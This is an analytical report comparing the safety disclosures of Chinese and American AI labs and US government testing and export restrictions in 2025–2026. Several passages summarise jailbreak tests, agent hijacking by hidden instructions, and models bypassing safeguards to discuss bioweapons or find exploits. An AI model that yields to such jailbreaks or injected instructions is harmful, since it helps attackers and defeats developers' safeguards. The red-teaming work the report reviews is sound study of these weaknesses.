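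Refusals matter more as models become more knowledgeable. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3, designed for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as pandemic pathogens. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes the company calling this "a precautionary and provisional action". So within four months of the interview, Anthropic was no longer willing to assume that its best model was harmless in this respect.

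This supports Amodei's advice to DeepSeek to take the risk seriously before its models became more capable. The advice applies especially to open weights, which a lab cannot recall.

Anthropic had an interest in the matter because it competed with DeepSeek and supported tighter limits on chip exports to China. Amodei argued for those limits in the same interview, and Clark used his answers to press Congress for them. Anthropic has good reason to keep its weapons questions secret, but outsiders then have to take its word for the results. Government testers are better placed to check such claims, and CAISI, the US testing body, has since evaluated DeepSeek's models. Still, Amodei said DeepSeek's engineers seemed talented and hoped they would copy Anthropic's safety methods.

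### Was DeepSeek less transparent?

Clark told Congress that "unlike all U.S. frontier AI labs", DeepSeek had made no public commitment to the basics of responsible development. This overlooks the Chinese safety commitments that DeepSeek signed in December 2024, which include testing and transparency. He had better grounds for saying that DeepSeek had published no safety framework and had not disclosed what testing, if any, it did before release.

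Stoyanovich had given another House committee almost the opposite impression in April. She credited DeepSeek with a "relatively high level of transparency" and compared it with the leading American labs on several points:

| What the lab discloses | Stoyanovich's assessment |
|---|---|
| Research methods | DeepSeek at least as open as Meta, the most open of the American labs |
| Weights | DeepSeek and Meta publish them; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not |
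| Evaluations | DeepSeek and Meta detailed, Anthropic moderate, OpenAI and Google less open |
| Training data | DeepSeek and Meta ahead of the others, though neither gives a full account |

The testimony contains careless errors, such as citing the R1 paper under the wrong title. But its main comparison is largely right, and anyone can check it. DeepSeek gave far more detail about how it built R1 than OpenAI had given about o1.

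Clark and Stoyanovich were talking about different information. Stoyanovich's definition of evaluation includes safety, but the DeepSeek results she cites cover languages, programming, mathematics and reasoning. She also relied on technical papers and did not compare the labs' system cards, where OpenAI and Anthropic report tests for dangerous capabilities. In January 2025, DeepSeek was very open about how its model worked but said almost nothing about how someone might misuse it, whereas OpenAI tended to disclose more about misuse than about how its models worked.

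Open weights partly make up for a missing safety report, because researchers can examine the model without the company's permission or its filters, though only after release. Stoyanovich herself warned that weights "provide no guarantees regarding a model's safety or correctness".

### The safety report that DeepSeek published later

DeepSeek did eventually publish safety results, in a long report supplementing the revised version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The peer-reviewed version appeared in Nature in September 2025, about eight months after the model's release and a week after Clark submitted his answers. By comparison, Google took 34 days to publish its dangerous-capability results for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the scores in DeepSeek's report come from a public leaderboard that the company consulted in April 2025, so it did at least part of this work after releasing R1.

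The report shows how much the app depended on filters. DeepSeek's service checks each message against a list of keywords and, if a conversation is suspicious, uses V3 to determine whether to retract the answer. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without this system, using HarmBench and 1,120 questions of its own, half in Chinese and half in English.

| Model | HarmBench safety score (higher is safer) | Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's questions (lower is safer) |
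|---|---|---|
| R1 without filters | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| R1 with filters | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 10.7% |
| o1 | 84.0% | 9.0% |

DeepSeek concludes that R1's safety is comparable to that of other leading models. That holds for the app, which has safety filters, but the model weights come without them. DeepSeek recommends that developers build a similar system, but they do not have to, and someone planning a crime would not. For the model without filters, DeepSeek's own figures largely support its critics, and the company openly classes it, like GPT-4o, as "relatively unsafe".

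DeepSeek blames R1's low HarmBench score on copyright, because the model would write out song lyrics on request. Copyright can explain only part of the low score. Copyright questions make up a quarter of HarmBench's 400 text prompts. If DeepSeek used the full set and R1 failed every copyright question, those failures would account for 25 of the 65 points it lost. The other 40 must come from other kinds of requests.

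With the filters on, R1 declined to answer 27.3% of DeepSeek's own questions, up from 5.6% without them, though o1 declined about half. The instructions for V3's review also require answers to comply with "relevant local policies, laws, and regulations". So the system that stops the app from giving advice on making drugs can also remove answers that displease the Chinese authorities, and users may be unable to tell why an answer was removed.

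DeepSeek measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, including in other languages and in response to jailbreaks. It did not report tests of how much real help the model could give someone planning a biological or cyber attack, which Google and OpenAI treat as a central question. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro also lacked such results, though Google added them in an update. That first version had much less information than DeepSeek's report on how often the model gave unsafe answers.

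## Kimi and DeepSeek V4: Chinese releases judged by the same paperwork

DeepSeek took about eight months to publish safety results for R1. Moonshot was much quicker with Kimi K2 in July 2025, taking at least five days less than Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety results are harder to find for three stronger Chinese models from 2026: Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Like Kimi K2, all three are open-weight.

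| Model | Release | Technical report | Delay | Safety content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | By 28 July 2025 | 6 to 17 days | Jailbreak tests; no dangerous-capability tests or outside safety testers |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 in apps, 27 July as weights | 27 July 2026 | 11 days for the apps, none for the weights | No safety results in the model card |
| DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 (preview), August 2026 (general) | June 2026 or earlier | Unclear | No safety section in the table of contents |
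| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | None found | Unknown | None found |

### What Moonshot tested on K2

Moonshot posted its technical report, *Kimi K2*, within 17 days of the model's release, and the report cites a leaderboard from day six. Google and OpenAI had each taken 22 days that spring. Moonshot revised the report in February 2026 but described the changes as minor, so the safety section was probably in the original version.

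For the safety tests, Moonshot used Promptfoo, a program that generates harmful requests and tries various ways of getting a model to answer them. People then reviewed the answers. Moonshot ran the same tests on two DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen3. One category, crime, covered eleven topics, from copyright violations to chemical and biological weapons. The table shows the share of these tests that each model passed.

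| Type of request | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 99.6% | 95.5% | 99.2% |
| With injected instructions | 75.8% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 98.5% |
| Repeatedly reworded | 57.6% | 21.2% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Escalating over a conversation | 56.1% | 31.8% | 42.4% | 59.1% |

K2 refused every plain request but failed more than 40% of the tests under each of the two strongest attacks. The percentages for the attacks fit 66 tests each, or six per topic, except for DeepSeek V3's score on injected instructions. Each attack on K2 therefore probably included only six requests about chemical and biological weapons, and Moonshot did not report those results separately. K2's lead over R1 on reworded requests (38 passes to 17) is too large to be chance, but its lead over Qwen3 (38 to 35) could easily be chance.

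Moonshot highlighted a difficult test of harmful content on which K2 did best, but did not mention that K2 came last or tied for last on several others. It also compared K2's coding scores with those of Claude and GPT-4.1 but left both out of the safety tests, so readers could not tell whether K2 was easier to misuse than its American rivals.

The tests measured whether K2 would answer dangerous questions, but Moonshot did not report how much K2's answers would help an attacker. Moonshot thanked two outside teams for helping to evaluate its coding scores but named no outside safety testers. Still, Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro model card also lacked dangerous-capability results, and Moonshot at least reported pass rates.

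### Less to read about stronger models

Moonshot AI released K3 in its apps and API on 16 July 2026. Its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), promised the weights by 27 July and conceded that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was small, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3 came second only to Fable 5 on one test of office work. OpenAI had excused the lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 by saying the model was not at the frontier, but that excuse would be weak for K3.

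*全量开源！中国AI模型力破西方偏见* (2026), from the Chinese state channel CCTV4, reports that K3's weights and technical report came out together on 27 July. People had therefore been using K3 for 11 days before they could read the report. Those who waited for the weights had the report from the start, but outsiders had no time to study it before Moonshot released the weights, which it could not undo.

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, compares K3 with five rivals on more than 40 benchmarks but includes no safety results. It mentions refusals only in a footnote about Moonshot's own coding test, which contains some cybersecurity tasks. Of the 80 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10, while Fable 5 refused one and triggered a fallback on 13. Moonshot disclosed these numbers because refusals can lower a model's score. The refusals and fallbacks also suggest that the rivals' safeguards were working. Moonshot gave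 no such count for K3.

The table of contents of *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) lists sections on architecture, training, benchmarks, Chinese writing and office work, but none on safety. This is a step back, because DeepSeek had published a long safety evaluation with the revised R1 paper only months earlier. DeepSeek called the first release of V4 a "preview", much as Google had called Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental". The label is an even weaker excuse for V4 than for Gemini, because anyone can download V4 and keep it. A better defense is DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 trailed the best models by three to six months.

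We found no technical report on GLM-5.2. Z.ai published benchmark scores in a blog post, and Moonshot used some of them in the K3 card. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an earlier model in the series, outlines tests of reasoning, coding and other practical work. Z.ai may have published safety results for GLM-5.2 somewhere less obvious. If not, it broke its promise more clearly than the other two companies, because it signed the Seoul commitments.

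California's law probably does not apply to V4, and may not apply to K3 either. DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for K2,

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a tenth of California's threshold and just under the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so DeepSeek's later training could have put V4 over the EU threshold. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so Moonshot would have passed the EU threshold by training it on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what it used for K2. Reaching California's threshold would have taken about 160 trillion, unless reinforcement learning added a great deal of computing. A watchdog would therefore have had a weaker legal case against Moonshot than the Midas Project had in its complaint against OpenAI.

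### Who complained

We found no safety researcher, campaigner or newspaper that criticized any of the three companies for a late or missing safety report on these models. But our search was modest and turned up only about a dozen articles and posts, mostly about K3 and mostly in English, with a few in Chinese or Romanian. We could easily have missed social media posts like those Marks and Barak wrote about Grok 4, though we were less likely to miss a protest or a parliamentary letter like those over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

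Most of the coverage was about performance, money and national rivalry. On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably K3 did real work. MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* linked the model to a fall in technology shares. In Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explained how giving away the weights could help Moonshot compete.

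The writers who did raise safety mostly objected to open weights. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* pointed out that people can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, which could then help hackers. It said Chinese open models did not yet seem capable of much damage. However, TechInformed reports that the American and British testing bodies found K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also focused on open weights, as its title suggests.

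The harshest remark Krywko quotes came from a competitor. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate. A year earlier, Barak, also at OpenAI, had criticized xAI for publishing no system card, and xAI answered that complaint by publishing one. Even a thorough safety report from Moonshot could not have answered Ball, because he objected to open weights as such. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* was skeptical of such criticism, saying that a few frontier labs were promoting the story that open models are dangerous and their own are safe.

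### Comparing K3 with Grok

Willison, who doesn't work for a rival lab, wrote about both xAI's and Moonshot's releases. A day after Grok 4 launched in July 2025, he pointed out that its card was missing. His note on K2 that week was about the model's size. A year later, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Willison (2026) called K3 "excellent" and discussed its size and license.

There is a simpler explanation for this than the leniency we are testing for. Grok 4 came out the same week its predecessor praised Hitler, which gave anyone reason to ask what testing xAI had done. His notes on the Kimi models were only short announcements that the weights were available.

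Grok 4.5 is a better match for K3. The two models came out eight days apart in July 2026, both ranked just behind the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither launch coincided with a scandal. SpaceXAI published its model card after six days, and Moonshot published its technical report after 11. Two small outlets, handyai and Forkast, complained about Grok 4.5's missing card, and we found no equivalent complaint about K3. That difference is much smaller than the one between Google and OpenAI in 2025, so it is almost no evidence that nationality affects scrutiny.

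The lack of criticism is harder to explain for GLM-5.2. Western critics of Google relied heavily on the Seoul commitments, which Moonshot and DeepSeek had not signed. Z.ai had signed them, and the American and British testers called its model the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June 2026. Yet we found nobody who held Z.ai to its promise. Z.ai has no London office the size of DeepMind's to protest outside, and GLM-5.2 never had Gemini's audience. Those differences could explain why there was no protest, but critics could still have pointed out the broken promise.

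### What outside testers found

Although few people asked for the missing reports, several outsiders tested the models themselves. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried the larger V4 model within weeks of its preview. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, used DeepSeek's own programming interface to ask for help with cyberattacks, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The model refused every direct request. The testers then tried three jailbreaks:

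| Jailbreak | Attacker's time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Published earlier for DeepSeek V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| Second method | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Third method | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first result is the most damaging to DeepSeek because someone had already shared that jailbreak on social media, and it worked on V4 unchanged. DeepSeek could have found the problem with a quick test before release. Struppek and colleagues also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

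That test had no American model for comparison, but in July FAR.AI published a ranking of four American models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in every field tested cost $58. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack and would probably have cost more than $14,000. SpaceXAI had reported in its own card that Grok 4.5 complied with only 0.73% of harmful requests under jailbreak attack, so a reassuring safety report does not guarantee that a model is secure.

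FAR.AI argued that frontier AI is only as safe as its weakest model, but it left DeepSeek V4 out of the ranking even though it had defeated V4's safeguards almost every time two months earlier. It may have considered V4 too far behind the frontier to include. Even so, readers saw Grok in last place without learning how a Chinese model would have ranked.

Companies that sell security tests also examined the Kimi models. SplxAI concluded that K2 was "not yet ready for safe deployment", even with extra safety instructions, and invited readers to order tests of models they owned. In July 2026, Mindgard jailbroke the later models K2.6 and K3 Swarm. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models then discussed biological weapons and assassinations and offered further ideas, though Mindgard did not establish whether any of the advice would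 work.

Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, told Fox News that American models had similar weaknesses and called them a fundamental flaw in the technology, according to Mediafax's *AI-ul chinezesc care a stârnit îngrijorare*. The Mint headline, by contrast, begins with "China's Kimi AI models".

Open weights also let anyone run tests that, on a hosted model, would need the developer's cooperation. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined K3 two weeks after the weights came out, once on Moonshot's service with its filter and once on another company's servers without it. The second setup also had the model's reasoning switched off, so the audit cannot isolate the filter's effect. Government testers have evaluated closed American models with their safeguards disabled, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI. An independent auditor like Agarwal would need permission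 from Anthropic or OpenAI to do the same with Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Leniency or low expectations

Chinese labs escaped a criticism about paperwork that Google and xAI received, but they were not treated favorably overall. Because K3 was Chinese and had open weights, it drew more alarm that month than Grok 4.5 did.

We think low expectations explain most of the silence about missing reports. Google's critics were angry because the company had published reports before and had promised to continue. Most people in the West didn't expect one from Moonshot or Z.ai, so they had no disappointment to write about. Barak's remark that "even" DeepSeek R1 sometimes needed a jailbreak fits this explanation. Some critics may also have assumed that a Chinese company would ignore them.

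Moonshot's dealings with Mindgard suggest that this assumption is wrong. Mindgard emailed the company about the jailbreak on 27 July, the day the K3 weights came out, wrote again about a week later, and published a blog post on 12 September. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, Mindgard heard back only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment. Moonshot then said that it welcomed outside testing and that its internal evaluations had found a high refusal rate for such requests, but it did not give the rate. Google also named its outside testers only after a journalist asked, so both companies seem to respond to publicity.

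Moonshot disclosed more with its next model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company's launch post of 24 October explained how it had measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits. Moonshot published the post before releasing the weights, which it promised by 4 November. Reducing the ability makes sense for an open-weight model because users can remove a refusal more easily than they can restore a missing skill.

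The refusals were still weak. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests but up to 99.4% under attack. This does not contradict Moonshot's claim about exploits, because a model can agree to help with a cyberattack and still be bad at it.

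## How the US government tests and restricts Chinese and American models

FAR.AI and Mindgard tested Chinese models on their own initiative, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, does so under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which instructs it to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them. CAISI also tests American models, but few of those results are public. Yet the models that the US government restricted in the summer of 2026 came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

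### American models against "adversary AI"

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models (R1, the May update R1-0528 and the newer V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. It was also 12 times more likely than the American models to be hijacked as an agent by hidden instructions, like those in Google's email test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as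 the American ones.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights of DeepSeek's models locally, so its tests didn't include the filters in DeepSeek's app. By DeepSeek's figures, those filters cut R1's unsafe answers by two thirds, so the results apply better to companies that download the model than to people who use the app. But open weights don't explain the whole gap between DeepSeek's models and the American ones. TechRepublic says the American models complied with 5 to 12% of jailbroken requests. If that range covers all four American models, it includes gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI also releases.

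The choice of American models is a bigger problem, because CAISI included nothing from Google, Meta or xAI. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, pointed out that xAI's Grok had a record of misinformation and hateful language. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models tend to do best in jailbreak tests, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 had done almost as badly as DeepSeek's R1 in Cisco's, and FAR.AI later jailbroke Grok 4.5 cheaply. The evaluation therefore shows that DeepSeek's models were easier to misuse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's, but it doesn't show how they compare with American models in general.

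CAISI cautioned that including a model was not an endorsement and that its measurements had known limitations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, was less careful. He described the report as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", although CAISI had tested models from only one foreign company.

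### Kimi, DeepSeek V4 and GLM

CAISI published its next evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, on 12 December 2025. It found the model the most capable yet from a Chinese developer but behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in programming and cybersecurity. In Chinese, the model agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points that CAISI tested, compared with 7% in English. CAISI reported that few people had downloaded the model. The published findings don't include jailbreak or hijacking results, so readers can't judge from them whether Moonshot had been careless.

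The same is true of the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) released on 1 May. It covered ability and price, and CAISI concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek had estimated three to six months.

CAISI calculated the gap with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

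p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results at once and reports ability on a scale where 200 points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260.

The gap depends heavily on a few tests. On six public benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming, V4 came within five points of Opus 4.6 and beat it on four. It did much worse on the other three:

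| Benchmark | What it measures | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 32% (estimated from a sample) | 46% |

CAISI weighted five subject areas equally. Hacking and abstract reasoning had one test each, and PortBench was one of two software engineering tests. If we apply those weights to the nine tests V4 took, the three tests in the table account for half the result.

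Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, or the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2. This is uncomfortable when the cabinet secretary who oversees CAISI talks about "adversary AI". CAISI says it uses hidden tests because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. It also says it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

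We find these reasons convincing, mainly because the ARC Prize Foundation, an independent group, created ARC-AGI-2. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points on that test and by 16 on CAISI's own PortBench, so the weakness isn't just a product of how the government wrote its test. DeepSeek also chose the benchmarks in its technical report and had an interest in choosing flattering ones. Still, it would help if a body outside the US government could run PortBench too.

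A different objection to the price comparison is that CAISI compared V4 with only one American model, the small GPT-5.4 mini, and so did not show how much a customer might save by switching from an expensive flagship. CAISI said that only GPT-5.4 mini remained after it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This is a sensible way to find the cheapest American substitute, but it excludes the comparisons in which DeepSeek would look cheapest. Even so, V4 cost less on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI published that result although it had reported in September that an American model did similar work for 35% less than DeepSeek's best.

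CAISI tested safeguards again in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most balanced of these reports. The report is dated 8 July but includes Z.ai's market value on 17 July. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

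CAISI again tested the models in different setups. The American models had the filters that come with their public versions, while the Chinese models ran without filters, as they would if someone ran them at home. CAISI disclosed this difference, and testing without filters is right for weights that anyone can download.

CAISI also noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards. This adds to the evidence from the last section that Z.ai broke its Seoul promise to report its models' limitations, though CAISI did not mention the promise.

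*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the model's weights. K3 did not manage to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome of an attack, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained to Lutnick in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the Action Plan called for them. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either.

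### What the public learns about American models

OpenAI and Anthropic have had testing agreements with the US government since 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, and that CAISI would evaluate their models before release. The Commerce Department soon deleted the details from its website. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* notes that nobody explained why and that the deletion didn't necessarily mean the program had ended.

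CAISI's list of publications at NIST includes pre-release tests of American models, done jointly with the British institute when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. We found no separate evaluation of an American model since the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. American results appear mainly for comparison in reports about Chinese models. For example, the GLM-5.2 report gives Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2% on a test of building exploits, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. Readers can see from this that American models have the most dangerous hacking skills, but not what CAISI told Anthropic about them. Anthropic, rather than CAISI, disclosed that the US government had helped test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its release.

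This difference has a decent reason. Companies will be less willing to give CAISI unreleased models, perhaps with the filters off, if competitors might use the results in their sales pitches. Flaws should also stay private until someone has fixed them. DeepSeek and Moonshot share nothing with CAISI in confidence when they put their weights online.

But this reason no longer applies once an American model is on the market and its maker has fixed the flaws. It never applied to American open-weight models such as gpt-oss and Llama, which CAISI can download and test without anyone's permission, as it does with Kimi. As far as we could find, CAISI has never published a report dedicated to gpt-oss or Llama. This difference seems to depend only on nationality, and it follows directly from the Action Plan's instruction to publish evaluations of Chinese models.

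American testing became more secret during 2026. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, his former employer. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on the models it reviewed, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. If that is correct, the pause was short for Chinese models, because the reports on GLM-5.2 and K3 came out in July.

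The administration also decided not to publish its new framework for evaluating advanced models. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) warned that such secrecy invites favoritism and asked whether a lab that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage once the government had approved its model. Outsiders can dispute CAISI's figures on DeepSeek because they were published, but they would have nothing to check if the government approved an American model privately.

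### The order against Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public in the second week of June 2026. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with more safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected users because of its hacking skills. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

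Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could let the government examine advanced models for up to a month before release. Taking part was voluntary, as Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns* notes, but Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs an export license. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by a law firm that advises companies on such rules, identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military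 intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown considered both uses novel. The department had never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that using software over the cloud is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would probably be unnecessary if the department already had that power. Rules aimed at the intelligence services of particular countries had never before been used to justify a ban on all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

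The government did not publicly say what the danger was. Even the letter gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had told officials that users could get around Fable's safeguards to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account of the technique, which it says amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked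 across a wide range of hacking tasks.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because neither side published the demonstration. Anthropic had a strong reason to play the problem down, because it had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks earlier. But FAR.AI's July ranking gives some support to Anthropic's account, since Fable 5 withstood every attack. Fable had returned with tighter safeguards by then, so the ranking is weaker evidence about the version that Commerce suspended.

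The department eased the order on 26 June by letting certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. It withdrew the license requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. One drawback for users was that Fable would now hand some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported for Fortune. This differs from the term's usual meaning in AI research, which is that a model does what its developers intend or what is good for people.

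### The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners instead of the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each one. We found no legal order requiring this. OpenAI said it had shown officials its plans and the model's abilities before the launch and had limited access at their request. It also said this kind of government control should not become the "long-term default", according to Fortune (2026).

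| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Days after public release | Before public release |
| Means | License requirement, with threatened penalties | Request that OpenAI accepted |
| Who could use the model | Nobody | About 20 approved partners |
| Duration | 18 days | About 12 days |
| What came before wider access | Security commitments by Anthropic | Testing by CAISI |

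The government's request was hard for OpenAI to refuse because it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's product offline. Quartz (2026) reports that the limits on Sol went beyond the voluntary review in Trump's executive order, and that Sol's skills in coding, biology and cybersecurity were among the reasons for the scrutiny. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, and by 8 July Axios was reporting that the administration had lifted the limits.

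### Policing recklessness or controlling access

A ban on foreigners would be poorly suited to punishing a careless release, because a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. As written, Lutnick's order barred a Canadian engineer at Anthropic from using Fable but did not stop an American criminal from misusing it. The order's legal grounds also concern who might obtain the technology and have little to do with how carefully the developer tested it. When Commerce first eased the order, it let selected users access the less restricted Mythos 5 but kept the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5 blocked.

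The limits on Sol fit the same explanation. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). We found no official who accused OpenAI of skipping tests or publishing too little.

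Safety did play a part. A reported jailbreak seems to have triggered the order against Fable, and Anthropic had to promise better security to get the model back. Keeping a powerful hacking tool away from most people while experts study it can also be a reasonable precaution, however its maker has behaved. But we think the government mainly wanted to control who had the capability. If it had mainly been concerned about reckless developers, it would have had an easier target in January, when Grok was publishing sexualized images of real people and federal agencies kept using it.

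Some observers suspected a grudge against Anthropic. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out the company, which the Pentagon had labeled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year. The limits on Sol weaken this theory, because they show that OpenAI wasn't exempt, but they don't rule it out. OpenAI received a request and kept some customers, while Anthropic was threatened with prosecution and lost all of its users for these models. And if Anthropic was right that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, Commerce left a model with a similar risk on the market.

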